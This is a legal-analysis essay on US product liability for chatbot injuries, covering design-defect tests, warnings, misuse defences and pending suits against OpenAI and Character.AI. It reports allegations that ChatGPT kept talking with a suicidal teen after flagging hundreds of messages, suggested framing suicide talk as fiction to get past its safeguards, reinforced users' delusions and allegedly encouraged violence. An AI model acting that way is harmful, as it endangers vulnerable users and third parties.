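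A developer that disclaims medical advice while knowing that people ask for it is in much the same position as General Motors. Like a collision, a wrong answer is unintended but certain to happen to someone if enough people use the product. The comparison is imperfect because all driving carries some risk of a crash, while people can use a chatbot for years without asking it about a drug. A developer could therefore argue that medical reliance is a separate activity rather than a hazard of normal use, but that argument would be hard to maintain when so many users ask about their health.

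In a 1972 case about a bread van, the Supreme Court of California took the same view of collisions but added that strict liability does not cover uses a maker could not reasonably foresee. It applied this distinction in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker, who had little training, was operating a high-lift loader at a building site because the regular operator thought the ground was too steep for it and had called in sick. When the load seemed to tip, Barker jumped off, and falling lumber hit him.

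The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous "for its intended use", and the jury found for the defendants by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment, partly because jurors might have decided that the manufacturer didn't intend an inexperienced worker to operate the loader, even though it could reasonably foresee that one would.

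Courts then had to decide how much carelessness a maker should expect from users. In *Ellsworth v. Sherne Lingerie, Inc.* (1985), a case before the Supreme Court of Maryland, Elizabeth Ellsworth was wearing a flannelette nightgown inside out while making coffee. As she reached over the stove, the gown caught fire on an exposed part of the burner and burned her severely. The trial judge let the jury consider whether she had misused the gown, and she lost at trial.

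The Supreme Court of Maryland ordered a new trial. It rejected the idea that misuse means any use the maker did not intend, because many unintended uses are easy to foresee. Since almost anything possible could be called foreseeable, the court limited the test to uses that are *reasonably* foreseeable. People sometimes wear nightclothes inside out and loose gowns come near stoves, so the wearer's carelessness, if she was careless, did not amount to misuse.

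Misuse defeated the claim in *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co., Inc.* (1984), a federal case in New Mexico. In 1980, Connie Daniell climbed into the trunk of a Ford LTD, intending to end her life, and was locked inside for nine days. She sued Ford for not fitting a release she could have reached and for not warning her. The judge dismissed the case before trial. He reasoned that a trunk's height, shape and latch make it very unlikely that an adult would climb in and shut the lid on purpose, and held the use unforeseeable as a matter of law. Ford therefore had no duty to design for that use or to warn of such an obvious danger.

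The judge distinguished Daniell from someone trapped by accident, and she lost because of how and why she got into the trunk. An internal trunk release was clearly feasible, since federal rules have required one in new cars since the 2002 model year, after children died in locked trunks. A chatbot developer could not easily argue, as the judge found in Daniell's case, that suicidal use was unforeseeable, because OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users may be suicidal. The developer could still argue, as the judge also found, that a person who deliberately seeks a harm is responsible for it.

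Cases between these two are hard to predict. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, published by In Compliance, lists examples from a treatise by David Owen. Courts have held it foreseeable that a baby will drink furniture polish from a bright red container that looks like a soft drink, and unforeseeable that someone will hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. They have disagreed about whether it is foreseeable that young people will rock a vending machine until it falls on them. Louisiana's statutory test covers uses a manufacturer should reasonably expect of ordinary people in similar circumstances.

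Marketing can also make a use foreseeable, according to In Compliance, if it shows people using the product in an unintended and unsafe way. A warning might have the same effect, since a claimant can argue that a maker would not warn against something it never expected. By that reasoning, a "not medical advice" disclaimer is evidence that the developer expected people to seek medical advice. Whether courts would accept this argument is unsettled, and they may not want to punish makers for warning people. The woman in the blood-thinner example has little need for this argument, because she can point to the advertisement.

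### What makes a design defective

Foreseeability alone does not make anyone liable. Kitchen knife makers can foresee that users will cut their fingers, but they are not liable for those injuries if the knives are free of defects.

Courts recognize three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California gave the example of the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A product has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, so every unit carries the same danger. It has a warning defect if it lacks adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

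A manufacturer is liable for manufacturing defects however careful it was. If a chatbot answers the warfarin question correctly 9,999 times and wrongly once, a court would probably treat the error as a question of design or warning instead. The error is a little like the defect in the soda bottle, but the software has not departed from its design when it gives the wrong answer. It is running the same model, with the same element of chance, as in every other conversation.

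*Barker* includes both main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors may consider the severity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and the disadvantages of that safer design for the product and its users.

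In California a claimant can win under either test, so a product has to meet consumer expectations and its design must also be no more dangerous than it needs to be. In an earlier case, the court had allowed a claim over a power mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see. A developer therefore can't win merely by showing that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and has to defend the design as well.

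*Barker* also requires the manufacturer to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. The court reasoned that the manufacturer has most of the evidence about alternatives and their costs. This rule would greatly help a user injured by a chatbot, who has no access to the developer's internal tests.

The Third Restatement, published in 1998, is less favourable to claimants. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Steenson (1998) notes in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that the Restatement rejects consumer expectations as a separate test. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the drafters thought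 that test could lead to excessive liability.

Under the Restatement's comments, a claimant need not find a competitor who already sells the safer design. Expert evidence that the maker could practically have adopted it may be enough. According to another comment, once a claimant has proved a foreseeable use, experts can easily know the physical risks of most products, but with drugs and chemicals she may have to prove that someone knew of the risk at the time. A chatbot can fail in ways nobody has seen before, but confusion about warfarin and ibuprofen is not a new kind of failure, because standard patient advice already warns of the danger of combining them.

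The comments on misuse treat it as relevant to whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm, and how to divide responsibility. Makers must consider foreseeable misuse when they choose a design, but some misuse is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that they have no duty to design against it. A developer may therefore foresee a use and still have no duty to design against it if it could not have made that use safer at a reasonable cost.

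States differ on how strictly they require claimants to show a safer alternative design. In Massachusetts, the claimant must show that a feasible change would have reduced the risk without costing too much or interfering with the product's performance. In *Kallio v. Ford Motor Co.* (1987), a case about a truck's parking gear, Minnesota's highest court declined to make a safer alternative a formal element but observed that successful claimants almost always present one. As Steenson explains, the court left room for claims without an alternative in the rare case where a product is so dangerous, and of so little use, that nobody should sell it in any form. General-purpose chatbots are too useful for that argument to succeed.

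### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

Under the Second Restatement of 1965, a seller could assume that people would read and follow its warnings, and a product that was safe when they did was not defective. The Third Restatement reverses this in comment l to section 2. A maker that can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design must do so rather than only warn about it. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on product warnings, describes the conflict between the two rules. State courts have divided over which to follow.

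FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which a man mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite having seen a prominent warning with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and in 1998 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the judgment in his favour.

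In Massachusetts, jurors judging a product's design may count an adequate warning in the manufacturer's favour. But a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by warning of a serious harm that a slight design change would have prevented. This rule suits chatbots well, given the evidence that general warnings do little to change users' behaviour.

When no reasonable redesign is available, a good warning is normally enough. Jurors in Massachusetts consider whether the average user would understand the warning, whether it fairly describes the nature and extent of the harm, and whether its tone is urgent enough. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and "not medical advice" are about the chatbot and don't mention the risk of bleeding from the drugs, which the user needed to know.

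Adding a warning costs almost nothing, so a court may be inclined to find a manufacturer careless for leaving one out. In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), Maryland's highest court held that a manufacturer must warn of hidden dangers in reasonably foreseeable uses. Teenagers had poured cologne on a lit candle to scent it, and the cologne caught fire. The maker could be liable without foreseeing that exact use, as long as it could foresee that its cologne might come near a flame. A developer could likewise be liable for a medication error without having foreseen the particular pair of drugs. But Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out that too many warnings can confuse people or make them stop paying attention, and a chatbot that attached one to every answer would have this problem.

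Warnings can also fail to reach the person who needs them. In *Ellsworth*, the fabric maker warned on its invoice that the material was flammable and shouldn't be worn near a source of fire. The nightgown company read the warning but didn't tell its customers. Similarly, if a pharmacy chain built an assistant on a licensed model, it could read the warnings in the developer's usage policy and not pass them on to its customers. Massachusetts has a defence for suppliers who sell in bulk and reasonably rely on a middleman to pass on their warnings, and a developer might try to extend it to models. Jurors would then consider how dangerous the product was and what the supplier knew about the middleman's reliability.

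A maker's duty to warn may continue after the sale. In Massachusetts, the duty applies if the maker learns of a significant risk that justifies the effort of warning people, and can identify and effectively reach those who need to know. Manufacturers of old machines often lose track of the owners, but a chatbot developer has its users' accounts and perhaps their past conversations. If it discovered that one version had been generating advice that people on warfarin could take ibuprofen, it might be able to find the users who had asked. Searching health conversations raises privacy problems, but the developer would find it hard to argue that it had no way to reach those users.

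A disclaimer of liability differs from a warning. Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, contract terms disclaiming or limiting liability do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim for physical injury from a new product. A court that followed section 18 would ignore the liability cap in OpenAI's terms when deciding who pays for the stomach bleed.

### Whether the defect caused the harm

The claimant also has to show that the defect caused the injury. The Supreme Court of Maryland illustrated this in *Ellsworth* with a man who attaches a brush to an electric drill and tries to clean his teeth with it. The drill has faulty wiring that can shock its user, but it injures his mouth because it spins too fast. His claim fails because the faulty wiring did not cause the injury.

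For the woman on warfarin, the doctors' finding connects the ibuprofen to the bleed. She would still need to prove that she took it because of the chatbot's answer, and that a safer design would have stopped her. This would be difficult if she had already decided to take ibuprofen and asked only for reassurance. Her saved conversation would help by showing what she asked and when.

A claim based on inadequate warnings is more complicated. Some courts presume that the claimant would have followed an adequate warning, but the maker can try to prove otherwise. A developer could cite the experiments in which general warnings had no detectable effect on users. This defence would be risky because the same experiments suggest that the developer's own warnings were inadequate.

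### How the user's own conduct counts

States disagree about who has to prove misuse, what it means and what effect it has. In *Ellsworth*, the Supreme Court of Maryland surveyed cases from across the country. Courts applying the law of Connecticut, Texas, Utah and Washington, among others, treated misuse as a defence for the maker to prove, while courts in Illinois, Iowa and Missouri treated it as part of the claimant's case. Most definitions depended on what the maker could foresee, but one Connecticut court required wilful or reckless conduct. Legislatures have since rewritten many of these rules, so the survey shows the range of approaches but may not reflect a particular state's current law.

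Maryland treats misuse as part of the claimant's case. A maker that proves unforeseeable misuse has shown that its product was not defective or that a defect did not cause the harm. A claimant's ordinary carelessness is not a defence to strict liability there, but she loses if she knew and understood the particular danger and unreasonably chose to face it.

Indiana treats misuse as a complete defence if the seller could not reasonably have expected it. In *Campbell Hausfeld v. Johnson* (2018), the state's highest court ruled against a man whose grinder injured him after he ignored its instructions to wear safety glasses and use a guard. A chatbot developer could argue that when its terms require users to check answers, that is also an instruction. But the developer has plenty of evidence that people don't check, which weakens this argument.

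Other states divide the loss under comparative fault. If the woman's bleed cost her $60,000 and a jury found her 25 percent responsible because she didn't ring a pharmacist, she would recover $45,000. She would recover the full amount if her carelessness were legally irrelevant, and nothing if it were a complete defence.

| State and type of claim | Effect of the user's conduct | What it could mean for the woman |
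|---|---|---|
| Maryland, strict liability | Unforeseeable misuse defeats the claim; carelessness does not | Full recovery if she proves a defect and causation |
| Massachusetts, implied warranty | Unreasonable use of a product she knew to be defective and dangerous is a complete bar | Full recovery or nothing, depending on what she knew |
| Massachusetts, negligence | Carelessness reduces damages, and bars them if her share exceeds half | Probably a reduced award |
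| New Mexico, strict liability | Misconduct reduces damages | Probably a reduced award |
| Indiana, product liability | Misuse that the seller could not reasonably expect is a complete bar | Full bar only if failing to check was unexpected |

A disclaimer is most likely to help a developer under the Massachusetts rule on implied warranty, the state's equivalent of strict liability. The maker has a defence if the user knew of the defect and used the product unreasonably, even if the maker foresaw that use. Jurors may infer what the user knew from warnings that came with the product, and she need not have understood the technical details of the defect. A chatbot's developer would argue that she had read every day that it could make mistakes and relied on it anyway.

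But the maker must prove that the user "actually knew and appreciated" the danger. A user can know that a chatbot sometimes gets things wrong without knowing that its answers about blood thinners are dangerous. Someone who believes an answer because it is clear and confident has not chosen to run the risk that it is false. The defence would be much stronger against a user who had already noticed the same chatbot make an error about warfarin.

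### What a safer chatbot would have done

The woman's case would probably depend on the chatbot's design. An ordinary user who had seen the advertisement might well expect the chatbot not to approve a combination that any pharmacist would question, and California jurors could find a defect under the consumer-expectations test. But since 1994, California courts have reserved that test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. A judge may decide that a language model is too complex for the test and require a comparison of the design's risks and benefits instead.

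A crude alternative design would refuse every question about combining medicines. Suppose a chatbot gets a million such questions a month, 50,000 of them about dangerous combinations. If it wrongly approves 1 percent of these and everyone follows its answers, 500 people take a dangerous combination. If it refuses and 5 percent of the 50,000 go ahead anyway, 2,500 people take one. Refusing would also turn away the other 950,000 people, some of whom would then go without a painkiller they could safely have taken.

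Refusal is safer only if people who get no answer take dangerous combinations less often than the chatbot wrongly approves them, which could be the case with a weak model. In Kousar and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6-terra approved 14.9 percent of the painkiller doses that it should have rejected. At that error rate, 7,450 of the 50,000 would take a dangerous combination, about three times as many as under refusal. The 14.9 percent comes from a different task, and the other figures are invented. A real case would require measuring both rates, which the developer is best placed to do.

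The woman's lawyers would do better to propose a narrower change. When a user names two medicines, the system could check the pair against a standard list of interactions before it answers, and tell the user to speak to a pharmacist if the list shows a serious risk. If this caught nine out of ten errors, the number of people affected in the example would fall from 500 to 50, and users would lose useful answers only through false alarms. A chatbot that includes the bleeding risk is also answering the woman's question correctly, which is more than warning her about the chatbot itself.

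The check would not help people who never mention taking warfarin, though the chatbot could ask what other medicines they use. OpenAI already sends conversations that show acute distress to a more careful model, so a developer would struggle to argue that treating a sensitive subject differently is not feasible.

The developer's best reply is that hindsight makes a check for this pair of drugs look obvious and cheap after a stomach bleed. People also ask chatbots about wild mushrooms, house wiring and thousands of other dangerous things, but the jury sees only the case that went wrong. Special checks for all of them would be expensive and would give users too many warnings. This is a serious objection to a duty to anticipate everything, but it is less persuasive for questions about common medicines, which many people ask and which the developer, in this example, encouraged in its advertising.

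A developer's reasons for leaving out a check may matter as much as the check's cost. In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) imagine a trial in which the claimant argues that an AI company could have built its system to "slow, escalate or qualify advice". In another scenario, the company turned safety features off by default because its own tests showed that they reduced engagement. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton work at the law firm BakerHostetler and invented these cases, which are therefore better evidence of what companies' lawyers worry about than of what juries do, but the worry is reasonable. Records showing that a developer tested an interaction check and dropped it because it blocked too many good answers would support the developer's defence, whereas a claimant's lawyers would want the jury to see records showing that it dropped the check because people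 closed the app sooner.

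## How courts are treating terms of use in chatbot injury cases

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company responded that he had broken ChatGPT's terms of use. This is the most direct attempt so far to use a developer's rules as a defence against an injury claim, and no court appears to have ruled on it as of early December 2026. Judges have spent more time on the earlier question of whether product liability law applies to chatbots.

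### Product, service or speech

A maker can be strictly liable for a defective product, but a company that provides a service is normally liable only for carelessness. If a chatbot's answers are speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution may limit both kinds of claim.

The developers' best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which distributed the book in the United States but had neither written nor edited it. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Putnam. It reasoned that strict liability was meant for physical things, that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that holding publishers liable for them would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also rejected the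 negligence claim, because a publisher has no general duty to check whether its books are accurate.

Like the mushroom collectors, the woman in the blood-thinner example was injured because of a false statement. But the court in *Winter* accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might be one if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. Her case also differs because Putnam passed on someone else's text, while a chatbot's developer builds the system that composes the answer and can change how it handles a question about two drugs.

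*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of these arguments in a chatbot case. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of her claims to proceed.

Conway treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). These included the app's failure to confirm users' ages. The ruling covers claims about the app's design but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The two kinds of claims are hard to separate when the alleged defect is a tendency to write harmful things.

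Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive information, but she was not prepared to decide that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Futurism quotes her as saying that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and in July 2025 she refused to certify an immediate appeal.

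Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The ruling therefore left open whether the app was defective, whether a defect caused Sewell's death, and whether the app's output might count as speech on a fuller record. No court will now answer those questions in Garcia's case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to.

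Courts in California have disagreed about similar questions involving social media. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California considered each challenged function separately instead of classifying whole platforms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a similar approach in two recent rulings, one of them about a chatbot. The courts asked whether the design worked like something that product liability law already regulates.

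OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as a "software-based service". If the court agrees, the families could not rely on *Barker*, the California decision that requires a manufacturer to justify a design once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. They could still sue for negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. The classification therefore affects how hard these cases are to win more than whether the families can bring them.

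OpenAI also invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people provide. This defence suits a forum better than a chatbot, because a chatbot user supplies the question but OpenAI's model generates the reply. The families have framed their claims around design partly to avoid Section 230.

### Raine v. OpenAI

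Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called his parents' case the first of its kind against OpenAI. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They plead both claims in strict liability and in negligence. According to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their design claim rests partly on the argument that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

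OpenAI's ability to detect that Adam was at risk is central to the case. The Raines allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that ChatGPT never ended the conversation. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to provide copyrighted text, which they say shows that OpenAI could block a subject when it wanted to. In an amended complaint that October, they added that OpenAI had twice relaxed its instructions on suicide before Adam died, so that ChatGPT would continue conversations it had once refused.

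In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by claiming that the injuries resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). The company cited terms that require teenagers to have a parent's or guardian's consent and forbid users to bypass its protective measures or use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also relied on clauses limiting its liability.

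Listing several kinds of "use" is standard in product cases. Defendants can lose a defence they leave out, so they list every one they might need, and the list does not show which ones OpenAI will argue at trial. The company's account of the facts may matter more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it, and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death.

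The referrals help OpenAI because they are evidence that its safeguards had some effect, but they also suggest that the system detected danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

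The rule against bypassing safeguards gives OpenAI its strongest argument about the terms. A user who presents a real plan as fiction makes the danger harder to detect, and a developer can fairly complain about that. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT suggested it could discuss the subject for a story. If so, Adam got around the safeguard by following the product's advice.

The consent rule is weaker because OpenAI did not check whether Adam's parents had agreed, and introduced parental controls only after they sued. The self-harm rule makes sense as a ban on seeking instructions, but it is an awkward defence because it denies people protection for being suicidal, which is the reason they need it.

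### A ban on a use the developer can see

OpenAI could use its terms as a contract, as evidence of misuse, or as a reason to reduce damages.

The contract argument looks weak in *Raine*. California law does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court applied the same rule to clauses that only cap damages for wilful injury. Adam was also a minor, and minors in California can cancel most contracts. If a minor dies, his heirs can cancel them for him. OpenAI could still show the terms to a jury as evidence of what it told users.

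Misuse is a complete defence in California only in extreme cases. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the maker must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI can hardly claim that use by suicidal people was unforeseeable, because it wrote a rule about self-harm, built a system to detect it, and later published figures that imply about 1.2 million such users a week.

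Even under strict liability, a jury could assign part of the fault to the user and reduce the damages. It would compare a 16-year-old's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of the same age. An adult who had read the rules and worked hard to defeat a safeguard might lose a large share of the damages.

OpenAI's best argument is that it took reasonable care by forbidding the use in its terms, training the model to discourage it and directing Adam to help. No design will stop every determined user. A company also doesn't "see" a conversation in the same sense when software scores billions of messages and no employee reads them. Spending ten minutes a week on each of those 1.2 million users would take about 5,000 full-time reviewers, who would be reading some of the most private conversations people have. Closing the accounts would be cheaper, but it could leave people in a crisis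 with nobody to talk to. And if every automated flag counted against a developer, developers would have a reason to build fewer detectors.

California precedent offers OpenAI some support. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot with no professional training or licence should not have a greater duty than the pastors did. The Raines can answer that the pastors' alleged fault was failing to act, whereas they accuse ChatGPT of making their son's condition worse.

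The families' best argument is that misusing a chatbot requires the chatbot's participation. A drill's maker is absent when someone misuses the drill, but OpenAI's system received each message, scored it for danger and wrote the reply. A ban in the terms of use is a weak defence if the company's system repeatedly detects violations and does nothing to stop them. Under OpenAI's terms, the company keeps its rights even when it fails to enforce a rule. That clause may preserve its right to close an account later, but it can't make a use unforeseeable after the system has detected it.

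The families have the stronger argument against the claim that a written ban defeats liability by itself. A ban requires no further action from the developer and does very little to protect someone in distress. OpenAI's concerns about scale and privacy are serious, but they bear on what it should have done after a conversation was flagged. It had options between reading every conversation and continuing as before. The model could have stopped discussing methods, shown a crisis line that stayed on the screen, or passed only the most alarming conversations to a person. If OpenAI took such steps and Adam evaded them, its case is considerably stronger, with or without the terms.

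### The coordinated California cases

San Francisco Superior Court is the court most likely to decide these questions first. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate lawsuits against OpenAI from several California counties. His order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP 5431, covers twelve cases, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, perhaps because their case was the oldest and a delay would set it back the most.

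Murphy also paused the cases, including any further challenges to the pleadings, until a permanent judge took over. The pause partly explains why there has been no early ruling on the terms. By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

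By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The claimants' lawyers told the court in their original petition that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each case. A ruling on the terms of use in one case would therefore influence the others, although a defence based on them fits some cases better than others.

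Several claimants are adults who allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. The rule on parental consent doesn't apply to adults, and talking to a chatbot about a supposed discovery is not using it for self-harm. In these cases OpenAI would have to rely on the instructions in its terms to evaluate output and not treat it as a sole source of truth. A person losing touch with reality would struggle to follow those instructions.

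Some of the newest suits raise this problem. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the claimants, announced three suits in October and expects them to join the coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix list a fourth, by James Gates, from the same day. Two of the claimants, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. According to their lawyer, Hill longed to talk to a loved one who had died, and Works wanted an authoritative, reliable source of information. OpenAI warns users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT as such a source, but several states accuse the company of promoting it as one.

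The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT led him from a book about Marcus Aurelius into dark conversations about life and death and did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias as a religious boy who liked art and photography and kept the peace among his friends.

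Mathias started using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was 13 or younger. OpenAI's minimum age is 13, so the company may be able to argue that he was too young for an account when he started. That would prove a breach of its terms, but it would also raise the question of how a child that young opened an account and kept it for three years.

### Victims who never accepted the terms

Other claims come from people hurt by a ChatGPT user, or from their families. OpenAI cannot enforce its terms of use against a victim who never agreed to them. It can still argue that the user's crime, rather than ChatGPT, caused the harm, and that it had no duty to protect a stranger.

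In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was conspiring against him. Adams's estate sued in state court, and its case is now one of the coordinated cases. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. Because Soelberg had accepted the terms of use and Adams had not, OpenAI could have a defence based on the terms in his estate's case but not in hers, even though both cases concern the same conversations.

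In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons* in favour of the state case. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, accurately lists this as a denied motion to dismiss, but that could mislead because Seeborg decided only that both cases could continue. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he noted a warning claim depends on what the company knew or should have known about the risk, and that the risk to Soelberg may differ from the risk to his mother. This matters for foreseeability because proof that OpenAI expected some users to harm themselves would not automatically show that it expected them to attack others.

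*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns a victim of a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

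Under Florida law, a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk generally owes a duty to those within it. The claimant therefore has a stronger argument that ChatGPT increased the danger than that OpenAI failed to report it. OpenAI's position is stronger if the gunman asked scattered questions that thousands of students, hunters and novelists also ask, and weaker if he described his plan, because the company would then have to explain why ChatGPT kept answering.

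OpenAI will find it harder to deny knowledge in the lawsuits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families filed seven suits in San Francisco that April, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The families may cite *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court required a therapist who should recognize that a patient is a serious danger to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A software company isn't a therapist, and it may not know who the victim will be. But if the allegation is true, OpenAI knew much more than it says it knew in Florida.

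A developer may also learn of a danger from the victim. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), a woman asked the San Francisco court for an emergency order against OpenAI over her former boyfriend's account. She alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and on 13 April a judge ordered it to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, but the order shows that a court can use a developer's control over an account to protect someone who is not a party to the user's contract.

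### When the answer is simply wrong

Most of these cases involve harmful conversations that lasted for months. The woman on warfarin received one wrong answer, and courts have said more about that kind of mistake.

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it produced a false summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia state court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI warned users, in its terms and on the screen, that the output could contain errors. The journalist also knew that ChatGPT made things up. He checked the claim, found it was false and never published it.

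OpenAI won *Walters* partly because of its warnings. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. The case involved a sceptical professional who had access to the real lawsuit. The reasoning therefore doesn't carry over easily to a patient who believes a chatbot's answer that ibuprofen is safe, takes it and is injured.

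In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website's chatbot had given a customer wrong information. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, although it linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but it did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

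Air Canada deployed the chatbot, and the tribunal did not consider whether the company that built it was responsible. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but a pharmacy chain whose assistant approved ibuprofen for a customer on warfarin would be in much the same position as the airline. The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because Air Canada's customers were asking the airline about its own rules.

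In a complaint filed in Chicago in March 2026, Nippon Life's American insurance company alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability case she had already settled, and that the company had to pay lawyers to respond to her filings. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement and of practising law without a licence. The usage policy that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 forbade tailored legal advice without a licensed professional. OpenAI can cite that rule as evidence that it did not intend this use, but Nippon Life can argue that the rule shows OpenAI expected it.

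| Case | Stage in early December 2026 | Role of terms or warnings |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Ruling on a motion to dismiss, then settlement | Not decided |
| *Raine* and the other coordinated cases | Pleadings; no ruling on liability | OpenAI's defence in *Raine*, undecided |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Ruling on procedure only | Not decided |
| *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* | Pleadings; OpenAI has asked for dismissal | The victim is not bound by them |
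| Tumbler Ridge suits | Pleadings | The victims are not bound by them |
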